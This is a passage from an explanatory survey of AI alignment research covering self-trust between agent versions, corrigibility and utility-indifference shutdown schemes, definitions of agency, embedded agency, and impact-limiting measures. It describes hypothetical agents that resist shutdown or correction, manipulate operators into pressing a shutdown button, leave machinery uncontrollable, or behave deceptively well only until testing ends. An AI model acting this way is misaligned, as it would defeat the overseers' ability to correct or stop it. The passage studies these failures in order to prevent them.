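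*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) replaces truth with a weaker notion, assertibility, and lets the second agent think but not act. The first agent then needs to approve only the particular judgements the second returns. For an agent that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite, which would remove some of the freedom that made the problem hard.

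*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* objects to the whole proof-based approach. It argues that agents that rely on proofs still have to assume how probable various environments are and how reliable their memories are. Because these assumptions are arbitrary, a proof about the environment is no more reliable than a statistical calculation. It adds that AI has succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning. This seems right as a warning against treating a proof as a guarantee about the world, but the question of how an agent could have good reason to trust a more capable successor arises for statistical agents too.

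According to Demski and colleagues, Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that any probabilistic agent tiles. Such an agent needs a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not yet proved or refuted. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues supplied one, called logical induction, which treats probabilities as prices at which traders can buy and sell bets. In ordinary probability theory, a rational agent never accepts a set of bets that is certain to lose money. An agent with limited time to think cannot avoid such bets if the bookmaker can compute more than it can, so logical induction requires only that they not be easy to find. The resulting beliefs have many good properties, including some that concern reasoning about oneself.

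Logical induction gives an agent beliefs, but the deliverable also needs a rule for making decisions. An agent may want to replace its rule even if the rule always serves the same goal. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being someone who would pay is worth $45 on average. Once you see heads, paying only loses you $10, and under the best-known decision theories you should refuse. An agent that follows one of these theories to make money would therefore want to rewrite itself before the toss, even though its goal hasn't changed.

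Demski and colleagues look for a rule without this defect. Their candidate is updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. They can show in a few lines that an agent that chooses its whole policy in one calculation never strictly prefers to modify itself. They assume that utility depends only on outward behaviour, and for every policy that involves self-modification, there is another that produces the same outward behaviour without it. But they find this unsatisfying, because an agent that decides everything at once never has to trust a later decision, and nobody could build a powerful agent that works like this.

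Their better theorem covers an agent that decides one action at a time. It needs five assumptions, including that each self-modification changes only one of the agent's responses and that the agent expects its choices to fit together. Another is that the agent can estimate how good its best later choice will be as accurately as if it knew that choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and they concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle. The theorem also rules out only a strict preference for self-modification, so an agent that considers a change exactly as good as no change might still make it.

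Nobody has yet successfully combined the two lines of work. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, which makes them a poor basis for an agent that acts on commitments it would have made at the start. At any time, the inductor has probabilities for only finitely many sentences, and a sentence describing all its current beliefs would be far too long to be one of them. A 2023 attempt to combine logical induction with updateless decision theory produced what Demski and colleagues call a not very good version, and no tiling theorem. They have conjectures about what to add. One difficulty is that the agent is part of the world it reasons about, which *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats as a problem in its own right.

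Other researchers accept a weaker guarantee. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats Löb's theorem as a limit on self-improving systems, but requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. The risk of losing the original goal grows with the number of successors. If each has a 1% chance of departing from it, independently of the others, the chance that a hundred in a row keep it is about 37%.

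### Compensating an agent for a change of goal

Solving the problem of goal stability would make openness to correction more urgent. The agent would carry any mistake in its first goal through every later version, even if it understood that its programmers had meant something else. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) explain in *Corrigibility* that such an agent would judge a correction by the goal it already has, and would rate it poorly.

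"Corrigibility" studies how to keep an agent open to correction, using the example of an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, and it should neither prevent a press nor cause one. It should build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, it should do its normal job.

Leaving an agent uncertain about its goal may make it open to correction, because it would treat an attempt to shut it down as evidence that it is doing something wrong. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that this works under some assumptions about the human's rationality and the agent's uncertainty, but that the agent may ignore a shutdown command if the human is likely to choose badly. Soares and colleagues describe a case in which the agent is uncertain about the wrong thing. Its programmers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction,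 and expect to be able to object if it does something alarming. The agent would try to learn from them whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist being switched off to stop it drugging people.

Armstrong (2010) took a different approach in *Utility indifference*. He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. A very intelligent AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. But it would have no reason to do so if it did not care whether the explosives went off.

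Armstrong later gave a formula for changing an agent's goal from u to v. After the change, the agent's utility is v plus a fixed compensation:

E(u | u kept) − E(v | u changed to v)

E stands for expected value. The first term is what the agent would have expected to get if nobody had changed its goal, and the second is what it expects to get under the new goal. If these are 10 and 4, the compensation is 6, so the agent expects 4 + 6 = 10 after the change, the same as before.

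Suppose there is an even chance that the operators will make the change, and the agent can prevent it by giving up 1 unit of utility. Without compensation, the agent expects 7 if it does nothing and 9 if it resists, so it resists. With compensation of 6, it expects 10 if it does nothing and 9 if it resists, so it does nothing. If the compensation were 12, the agent would expect 16 after the change and would try to bring it about. Once the change has happened, the compensation is a constant and doesn't affect the agent's choices, so the agent pursues v as it normally would.

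The compensation also has to change with the agent's circumstances. An agent that is indifferent at first may win the lottery, and then it has more to lose from being shut down. Soares and colleagues therefore recalculate the compensation for each action the agent might take. They prove that the resulting agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it will not give up anything, however small, to make a press more or less likely. Until it sees whether anyone has pressed the button, it behaves exactly like an ordinary maximiser that is certain nobody will.

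### What indifference leaves out

An agent that is certain nobody will press its button has no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues imagine such an agent writing software for heavy construction machinery. It could make the machines stop when someone presses the button, but it won't if doing so is even slightly inconvenient. Suppose the agent expects 10 from its normal work if the machines ignore the button, but a shutdown would then be a disaster, worth −1,000 by the shutdown goal. The compensation is the difference, 1,010, so the agent still expects 10 if someone presses the button. If it spends a little time making the machines obey, it expects 9.99 whether or not someone presses the button. It therefore leaves the machines uncontrollable, because the formula compensates it for the harm this does.

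Another hole arises because the formula conditions on the button not being pressed. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the value of the unpressed case is 10, and the compensation raises the pressed case to 10 too. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't change the coin's odds. An agent that could not reach its own button might commit to doing damage whenever things went badly, so that people would press the button.

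Soares and colleagues think the coin problem might be fixable if the agent reasoned about what its actions cause rather than what they are evidence for. They are less hopeful about the machinery, because compensating the agent for its losses is central to the method. They say Armstrong's own version avoids that failure but still makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs and take bad gambles. Simply telling the agent to preserve the button above all else would not work either, since it might then use enormous resources repeatedly checking that the button works. Someone also still has to define shutdown. If the agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby, while taking the building down safely could require parts of the agent to keep running for days.

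These results make the conflict between goal stability and correction more precise. In principle, a stable utility function could include the button, so that the agent would protect the button along with its other goals. Arbital's *Utility indifference* poses the problem of building such an agent, which would want to preserve the switch between its two goals even when it could modify itself, but would not want to cause or prevent the switch's use. Armstrong's compensation makes the agent indifferent to whether anyone uses the switch, but in the version that Soares and colleagues tested, the agent is also indifferent to whether the switch exists.

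### Later proofs and changed requirements

Later work has mostly spelled out the conditions for success. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines agents that learn a person's goals by working with that person. In one version, the compensation for shutdown equals what the agent would expect to receive once it reaches the point where someone could press the shutdown button. The agent may then still gain by avoiding that point or by turning itself into an agent with no button. The proposed fix sets the compensation equal to what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown.

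*Human Control* (2023) proves that indifference leads to a mild form of obedience to shutdown instructions under four conditions: the human stays vigilant; the human can still shut down the agent and any agents it has built, whatever it did earlier; the agent gives some probability to every instruction it could receive; and caution has no downside. The machinery from the construction site breaks the second condition, and the paper includes an example in which indifference produces an agent that does not follow instructions. The theorem is useful mainly because engineers can at least try to check its conditions. However, it assumes that the human can still stop the machines, which Soares and colleagues had hoped the agent itself would ensure.

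Agents that learn their goals from people avoid some of these difficulties, because they have a reason to accept feedback. But *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) points out that these agents also have an incentive to manipulate people into giving feedback that removes obstacles to a higher score.

Nobody can add a term to the utility function of a system trained by reward if nobody has written that function down. Armstrong's slides include a method for a simple case, in which operators sometimes interrupt a system while it is still learning. Some learning rules estimate the value of a step from the best action available next, and others from the action that actually follows. If operators often stop a robot at a particular door, a robot that uses the second kind of rule will learn that going near the door is worth less, and may come to avoid it. The method instead calculates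 the value from the action the robot would have taken without the interruption, so that interruptions don't distort what it learns. It gives no assurance about a system that can already predict when its operators will step in and plan around them.

Other researchers have questioned the requirements. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes building systems whose goal is to be shut down. If such a system escaped human control, it would switch itself off and harm nobody, and the shutdown would serve as a warning about its abilities. Soares and colleagues had already raised the main objection, that an agent that wants to be shut down but cannot reach the button has a reason to manipulate or threaten people into pressing it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* argues that this problem is not so serious.

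*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) also drops the ban on causing shutdown, but for a different reason. An agent that sees its actions leading to a catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to stop it. The agent must still shut down when told to and must not try to prevent the instruction, but only in specified circumstances, and the instruction can be any kind of shutdown request instead of a button press. These changes make the subproblem easier to state and probably easier to solve. But this version leaves out honesty and the repair of broken safety measures, which Soares and colleagues included in corrigibility, and somebody has to decide which circumstances count.

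Demski and colleagues suggest treating both goal stability and corrigibility as questions of trust. An agent trusts its later self if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that self. It is corrigible if it trusts its operators in the same sense and is content to let them make their own decisions, including whether to change it. So far their theorems cover only an agent's trust in itself, and the main one assumes that the agent knows the rule it will use to make later decisions. An agent would not usually know the rule a person will use.

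## Saying what an agent is

The work on goal stability and correction assumes that someone can already identify the agent. Soares and colleagues want a corrigible system to build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands. To enforce this, someone must be able to tell whether software the system has written is an agent.

Solving this subproblem requires a definition of "agent" that separates agents from other systems. People must also be able to use it to find agents inside a system and among the things the system builds, because agents can arise in either place without anyone planning them. Finally, the definition must help people identify when something has overridden a human's choice, since operators whom an AI has drugged or deceived into approving a plan have not really approved it.

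No definition of "agent" is generally accepted. The computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings wrote in 1995 that the term "defies attempts to produce a single universally accepted definition". According to *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025), technical papers now often call AI systems agents whether or not they meet any deeper criteria. Three proposed definitions are more exact, and are based on prediction, cause and degree respectively. A thermostat, a chess program and a language model with tools such as a web browser are good test cases for them.

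### Agents as systems that goals predict

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished two ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. The intentional stance treats the thing as if it had beliefs and desires and chose rationally. Describing a falling stone as wanting to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newtonian physics predicts directly.

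Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs and considers two families of explanation. A device explanation is a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs. An agent explanation is a utility function, together with the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for it. The observer averages over all the explanations in each family, for instance by giving shorter ones more weight, to find how probable each family makes the recorded behaviour. Call the results D for devices and G for agents. If both families were equally likely at the start, then

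P(agent, given the behaviour) = G / (G + D)

If the behaviour has probability 0.03 under the agent explanations and 0.01 under the device explanations, the system is an agent with probability 0.75.

A thermostat is a borderline case because describing it as a device ("start heating if the temperature is below the setting") is about as simple as describing it as an agent ("keep the temperature close to the setting"). Orseau and colleagues also consider AlphaGo's policy network, which plays the board game Go at a high level even without searching ahead. Describing it as a device would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the agent description, "it wants to win at Go", is very short. A strong chess program should count as an agent for the same reason. A language model is harder to classify because its goal changes with each request. While it is booking a flight, the goal of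 booking that flight may predict its actions well, and the method allows agents to switch goals, but only rarely.

The answer depends on how the observer measures simplicity. If the measure ignores computing time, any agent can be rewritten as a device that contains a general-purpose planner and a goal, so the agent explanation can be simpler by at most the fixed length of the planner's description. Counting computing time removes this limit, but then everything may look like an agent, because the agent family's planning isn't counted. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by counting the length of each goal twice. This seems reasonable but somewhat arbitrary, and it could decide a close case like the thermostat.

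### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm is an agent by this definition because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would do nothing different if the pipe were wider. A method that looks only at behaviour may mistake the rock for an agent, since its behaviour is perfect if the goal is to stop the water.

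They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The ice is slippery, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gives the mouse a 70% chance of getting the cheese, and going left gives it 30%. An experimenter can find the decision and the goal as follows:

1. Change one fact about how the world works, keep the others fixed, and give the mouse time to learn about the change. If the cheese is now usually on the left, the mouse should start going left. It should also go left if the ice usually carries it the wrong way.
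2. Make the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. It should stop responding to changes in the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means. Getting the cheese leads to nothing further in this model and still matters, so that is the goal.
3. Make the mouse's choice irrelevant to everything that follows. If it no longer responds to where the cheese is, its earlier responses were for the sake of the cheese, and the choice was a decision.

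Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, a general version of this procedure correctly identifies every decision and goal. Two of these assumptions rarely hold in real systems: that agents always choose optimally, and that the experimenter can make every change the test needs.

If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so by this definition the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The same is true of most systems trained by reward, because the training process adapts but the finished policy does not. A fixed chess network would keep playing for checkmate even if the rules now made the checkmated player the winner, so it fails the test, although the prediction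 method would call it an agent. A chess program that searches ahead using whatever rules it is given would pass. A language model's weights are also fixed, but if it reads in a tool's instructions that the delete command now only archives files, it will probably use the command differently, so it plausibly counts as an agent for changes it can read about.

The causal method can also find agents inside a system, but the number it finds depends on how detailed the causal diagram is. In one common design for reinforcement learning, a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor chooses actions that the critic rates highly. A detailed diagram contains two agents, a critic that aims to predict accurately and an actor that aims for high ratings from the critic. A coarser diagram contains one agent that aims for reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both diagrams accurate.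 This is a problem for any rule about which other agents a system may build, because the same machine can be counted as one agent or two.

### Degrees of goal-directedness

A definition can also give a score instead of a yes or no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from a utility function and work out how agents of varying competence would behave if they were pursuing it and were otherwise as random as possible. The score measures how much better the most accurate of these models predicts the system's real behaviour than random guessing does. For a single decision, it is

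score = max over β of the average of [log p(action) − log(1/n)]

where n is the number of available actions and p(action) is proportional to exp(β × expected utility). The number β measures how reliably the imagined agent picks the better action.

Suppose a mouse sees the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. The best value of β is log 2, which gives the cheese a probability of 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8 and so matches the mouse's behaviour. The average log probability is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because its movements are just as predictable from where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse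 a negative score instead.

A system scores zero for a goal it cannot affect. It scores less for an easy goal, because many policies achieve it by accident. A thermostat that always chooses correctly between on and off can score up to log 2, or about 0.69, per decision. A chess player choosing among 30 legal moves can score up to log 30, or about 3.4, if there is always a single best move. This fits the intuition that chess takes more agency. But scores add up over decisions, so after about 200 decisions the thermostat would overtake a chess player who had made 40 moves. Fair comparisons therefore have to use tasks of similar size.

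For a language model, the score depends on which outcomes the utility function covers. If it covers the text the model writes, any model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly those answers. A utility function over something outside the model, such as whether the program it is writing passes its tests, is more informative. But a system that strongly pursues an outcome nobody thought to measure may get a misleadingly low score.

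The table summarises how the definitions apply. Only the thermostat's results for prediction and cause come directly from the papers, and the rest are inferences.

| Definition | Thermostat | Chess program | Language model with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | borderline | agent, if it plays well | agent during a task, if the task predicts its actions |
| Cause | agent only together with its designers | agent if it can plan under new rules | agent for changes it can read about |
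| Degree | up to 0.69 per decision | up to about 3.4 per move | depends on the outcomes measured |

### When the agent is part of the world

All three methods start with someone deciding where the system ends and its surroundings begin. Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to explain why this is a problem. Alexei is playing a video game. He affects it only through the controller, can hold the whole game in his head, and never has to think about himself. Most theories of rational action describe agents like him. Emmy, like any real robot or person, is inside the world she is trying to change, smaller than it, and made of the same material. Demski and Garrabrant derive four connected subproblems from her situation.

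The first is decision theory. An agent normally chooses by comparing what would happen after each action, but an agent that is part of the world may be able to work out what it will do, and then the other actions are impossible. Suppose a program can take $5 or $10. It searches for a proof that taking $5 pays more, takes $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes $10. Let P be the statement "if the program takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets nothing". If P had a proof, the program would find it and take $5. P would then be true, because the program would get $5, and in logic an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false. The program can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, which also obstructed trust between agents, P is then provable, so given enough time to search, the program takes $5.

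The second subproblem is to model the world from inside it. The usual method is to list every way the world might be and cross out the ones that conflict with observation. An agent smaller than its world cannot store even one complete description of it, so the true description is never on the agent's list, and many guarantees about learning no longer hold. The third subproblem, robust delegation, includes how an agent can trust a more capable successor and how the successor can learn goals from something less intelligent than itself.

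The fourth, subsystem alignment, concerns agents inside the agent. A system might have one part that forms beliefs and another that acts, using those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the acting part becomes much more capable, fooling the other part may be easier than improving the world. Demski and Garrabrant therefore want designs that do not depend on the parts being equally powerful.

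Dividing up work can create such conflicts. A house-building system might give the stairs to a subsystem. If the subsystem's only goal is good stairs, it may spoil the house to improve them. If its goal is a good house, the system now contains a second house-builder and has saved no effort. The system also has to ensure that the subsystem builds good stairs instead of just convincing the rest of the system that it has. Demski and Garrabrant think these difficulties may be manageable when people design the subsystems deliberately.

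They are more worried about search. When people do not know how to solve a problem, they can have a computer try many programs and keep one that works. That program may be a mesa-optimiser, whose objective only has to produce good results in the cases checked. A search for something that makes pizza might find a program whose objective is to knead dough. If the program is deceptively aligned, it will behave well only until the tests are over.

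Demski and Garrabrant use a simple example to show how little testing can prove. A program should only ever print 1, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. The testers cannot understand its code and can only watch what it prints. Some programs print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. To be certain about a program, the testers would have to watch it for the longest time that any program of the same length takes to print its first 0. As programs get longer, this time grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. Testing only fast programs does not help, because a slightly longer program can wait much longer with little computation.

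This result concerns certainty in the worst case, and ordinary training may rarely produce such programs. It also does not apply if the testers can read the code. But it reveals a hole in definitions based on behaviour, since a hidden agent and a harmless program can behave identically for as long as anyone watches. The causal test is better in principle because the testers change the world and look for a response. However, an agent that recognised the experiment could choose not to respond.

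### Why manipulation is hard to define

It is hard to say when something has overridden a human's choice because, as Armstrong points out, people are not idealised agents. Their values change when they are tired, in love or listening to a good argument, so they have no fixed set of values that an outsider could leave unchanged. Inferring what people want from such inconsistent behaviour is a separate subproblem. Armstrong attributes one well-known failure, in which an AI gets its reward by taking control of the human who gives it, partly to people not being idealised agents.

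The causal approach can represent some cases of a human being overridden. Kenton and colleagues draw a diagram of an AI whose decisions a human can replace before they take effect. If the AI could replace the human's decisions instead, the same diagram would describe a machine that ignores its stop button. But the diagram doesn't capture manipulation, which changes the decision itself. Someone who hands over money at gunpoint still passes the test for agency, because she acts for the consequences and would keep the money if she knew the gun was a toy.

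Another approach is to examine whatever is doing the influencing. Recommender systems may push users towards extreme views because people who hold them are easier to predict. One proposed remedy was to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would have no incentive to change them. Kenton and colleagues point out that such a model usually comes from data on past users' clicks. If people reacted differently to recommendations, that would change the data, which would change the model and then the system's policy. The system therefore still adapts to how it influences people, which Kenton and colleagues interpret as goal-directed influence. This test is a useful partial solution because it separates directed from accidental influence. But a good teacher also adapts to how pupils respond, so somebody still has to decide which kinds of directed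 influence are acceptable.

### Measuring language models

Recent experiments have mostly measured how far a language model pursues a goal that the experimenters give it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate this from ability, since a weak model may fail while doing its best. Their score is

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

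If random choices build a 15 cm tower on average, the model builds a 16 cm tower, and its abilities would allow 17 cm, the model scores 0.5.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, in a simulated world of three to five blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, with errors of about 10%. To find out what the model was capable of, the researchers separately asked it to estimate the height of one block, then simulated how well it would build if it always measured as carefully as it did there. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random disruptions and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

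Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and started building without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best. The models came in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable property. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

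A low score does not show that a model lacks goals, because the model may be pursuing a different one. For example, Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, which would conflict with measuring carefully. They also left out models trained to reason at length, because these often invented the environment's replies, so the results are weak evidence about current models, many of which reason this way.

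Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, argue that behaviour alone is not enough to evaluate goal-directedness, partly because a system with bad goals could behave well whenever that was useful. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, find its way to a goal square on grids of different sizes. It made an optimal move 97.3% of the time on 7×7 grids and 78.7% on 15×15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the grids made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. But when there was no door, it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistakes were moves towards the key.

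The researchers then trained small classifiers, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The best probes identified about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many mistakes came from an imprecise internal representation of the grid rather than from a failure to pursue the goal. The evidence is suggestive but weak. There are only four possible moves, and often more than one is optimal, so a wrong move can easily be right on a slightly different map. Overall, about 87% of the model's moves were right on the real grid, compared with 82.5% on the reconstructed one. Altering the internal activity at a single layer also did not change the model's moves,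 so it is unclear whether the model uses the information that the probes found.

Defining agency by degree is currently the easiest of the three approaches to use on language models, but only because the experimenters supply much of what a definition should help them find. In both studies, they chose the goal, decided what counted as the system, and built a world small enough to calculate what a good result would be. Even the probes were trained on grids where the researchers had already labelled the goal. Someone looking for an unplanned agent inside a larger system would not have those labels.

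## Limiting side effects and effort

Even without a settled definition of an agent, people might be able to build a reduced-impact (or low-impact) system, which does its task while changing little else. They would need a measure of impact that they can define without listing everything humans value, and that permits the task but forbids large side effects.

Researchers hope that "big" is easier to define than "bad". Suppose an agent asked to fill a cauldron builds a self-replicating robot that fills it and then floods the nearby towns. The agent's makers could try to teach it that flooding towns is bad, and do the same for everything else that might go wrong. Or they could have it avoid all big changes, including the flood. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, point out that filtering spam from an account is compatible with shutting down the whole internet,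 and that curing a person's cancer is compatible with killing her. They want an AI that filters a few more messages or kills a few cancer cells and otherwise leaves things alone.

### Comparing the world with and without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein give the agent the utility function

U = u − μR

Here u rewards the task, R measures impact, and μ sets the weight given to impact. Because u has an upper limit that the agent can nearly reach without much difficulty, and R has none, no gain on the task can make up for a huge impact. Armstrong used the same formula, without μ, in his 2016 slides.

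To measure impact, the agent needs a baseline to compare the world with. Armstrong and Levinstein choose the world in which the AI was never turned on. To make this a real possibility, they send the AI's start signal through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that it does not.

The two worlds will always differ somehow, if only in the positions of particles, so R has to ignore trivial differences. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe each possible future by a list of values, V. The list might include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, along with millions or billions of others. Then

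R = the largest value, over all possible lists V, of |P(V given X) − P(V given ¬X)|

The idea is that these variables don't have to matter to anyone, because an AI could not take over the world without disturbing many of them. Effects the AI cannot predict also have little influence on R, because R compares probabilities. If the AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, and that person's vote then decides an election, the effect is large, but the AI could not have predicted it, so the probabilities it calculates hardly change.

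However, taking the largest single difference seems too lenient. If a million lists are equally likely without the AI, and a different million are equally likely with it, then the AI has changed the future completely, but no list's probability has changed by more than one in a million. Adding up the differences would detect this, and Armstrong and Levinstein allow for other versions of the formula. The measure may also miss harms that are bad but small, such as killing the cancer patient, which would hardly affect the air pressure in Dhaka.

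They also suggest measuring how easily someone could tell, perhaps fifty years later, whether the AI had been turned on. If no trace remains of a person who lived in 19th-century London, that person probably had little impact. By this standard, an AI has a large impact if a small random sample of facts about the future is enough to show that it was turned on.

### Comparing what remains possible

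Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure impact by what the agent can still bring about. At each step, the agent receives

task reward − β × d

where d is the difference between the current state of the world and a baseline state, and β does the same job as μ. A penalty is more flexible than a ban. If someone wants an omelette, the reward for making it can outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs, but the small amount of time saved by walking into a vase does not outweigh the penalty for breaking the vase.

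One simple choice for d is how hard it is to get back to the baseline. But an agent that has broken one vase cannot get back at all, so breaking ninety-nine more costs it nothing. Relative reachability avoids this by considering every state the world could be in:

d = average over all states z of max(0, reach from the baseline to z − reach from the current state to z)

In the simplest version, "reach" is the highest probability with which the agent could ever bring about z. A discounted version also accounts for how long this would take.

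Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, consider goals instead of states. They assume that designers will often get the reward wrong at first and correct it later. If a factory robot breaks expensive equipment in the meantime, the correction comes too late. Broken equipment also gets in the way of many other goals, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody has told it what that is. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent

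task reward − λ × (sum of |Q(action) − Q(nothing)|) / (sum of Q(nothing))

Each sum runs over a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Q(action) is the most the agent could expect to get for one of these goals after taking the action, and Q(nothing) is the most it could expect after doing nothing for one step. The number λ sets the size of the penalty.

For example, suppose a robot has to cross a room that contains two vases. The short route breaks the left vase and earns 1, while the long route breaks nothing and earns 0.9 because it takes more time. Ignoring the robot's position, the room has four possible states: both vases whole, only the left one whole, only the right one whole, and neither whole. At the start, the robot can bring about all four. Once it has broken the left vase, it can bring about only the last two, so relative reachability gives d = 2/4 = 0.5. Breaking both vases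 would give d = 0.75. If β is 0.5, the short route earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so the robot takes the long one. If β is only 0.1, the short route earns 0.95, so the robot takes it and breaks the vase.

For AUP, suppose the robot has three auxiliary goals:

| Auxiliary goal | Best result after doing nothing | Best result after breaking the left vase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put flowers in the left vase | 10 | 0 | 10 |
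| Put flowers in the right vase | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Make a mosaic out of shards | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Sum | 24 | | 12 |

The penalty is λ × 12/24. If λ is 0.5, the short route again earns 0.75, but the match is a coincidence of the numbers in this example. The mosaic adds to the penalty even though breaking the vase makes the mosaic easier, whereas relative reachability would ignore such a gain.

Turner and colleagues penalize gains in what an agent can achieve, as well as losses, to discourage it from avoiding shutdown. A robot that hides from people who want to switch it off can achieve more than it could if they succeeded, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply to hiding. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains can also make it harder for the agent to bring about changes that people want.

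### Experiments in gridworlds and SafeLife

Researchers first tested these measures in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline, which is much like Armstrong and Levinstein's, is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

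They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes, tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300, and kept the best. An agent scored 1 for the behaviour they wanted and 0 for the unwanted behaviour they were testing for.

In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, and the agent can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. With the starting-state baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish and scored 0, because letting the person eat it would have been an irreversible change. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, so the penalty made things worse. The simple measure avoided causing this behaviour only because the starting state was out of reach whatever the agent did, which made its penalty constant.

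In another gridworld, the agent earned its reward by taking a vase off a belt before the vase fell and broke. With the inaction baseline, an agent using discounted relative reachability collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. It also scored 0, compared with 0.98 for an agent with no penalty. In the third gridworld, taking the shortest path to the goal meant pushing a box into a corner from which it could not be recovered. Agents with no penalty or with the simple measure took this path, while relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1 with every baseline. Both measures did well in all three gridworlds when they used the stepwise baseline.

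Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds and gave their agents 30 random auxiliary goals. The table shows results for an ordinary learner with no penalty, relative reachability with its original inaction baseline, and two versions of AUP. One version learned by trial and error, and the other planned nine steps ahead using a perfect model of its world.

| Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP, trial and error | AUP, planning |
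|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | failed | passed | passed | passed |
| Bumping into a person | failed | passed | passed | passed |
| Disabling the off-switch | failed | failed | failed | passed |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back | passed | failed | passed | passed |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | passed | passed | passed | passed |

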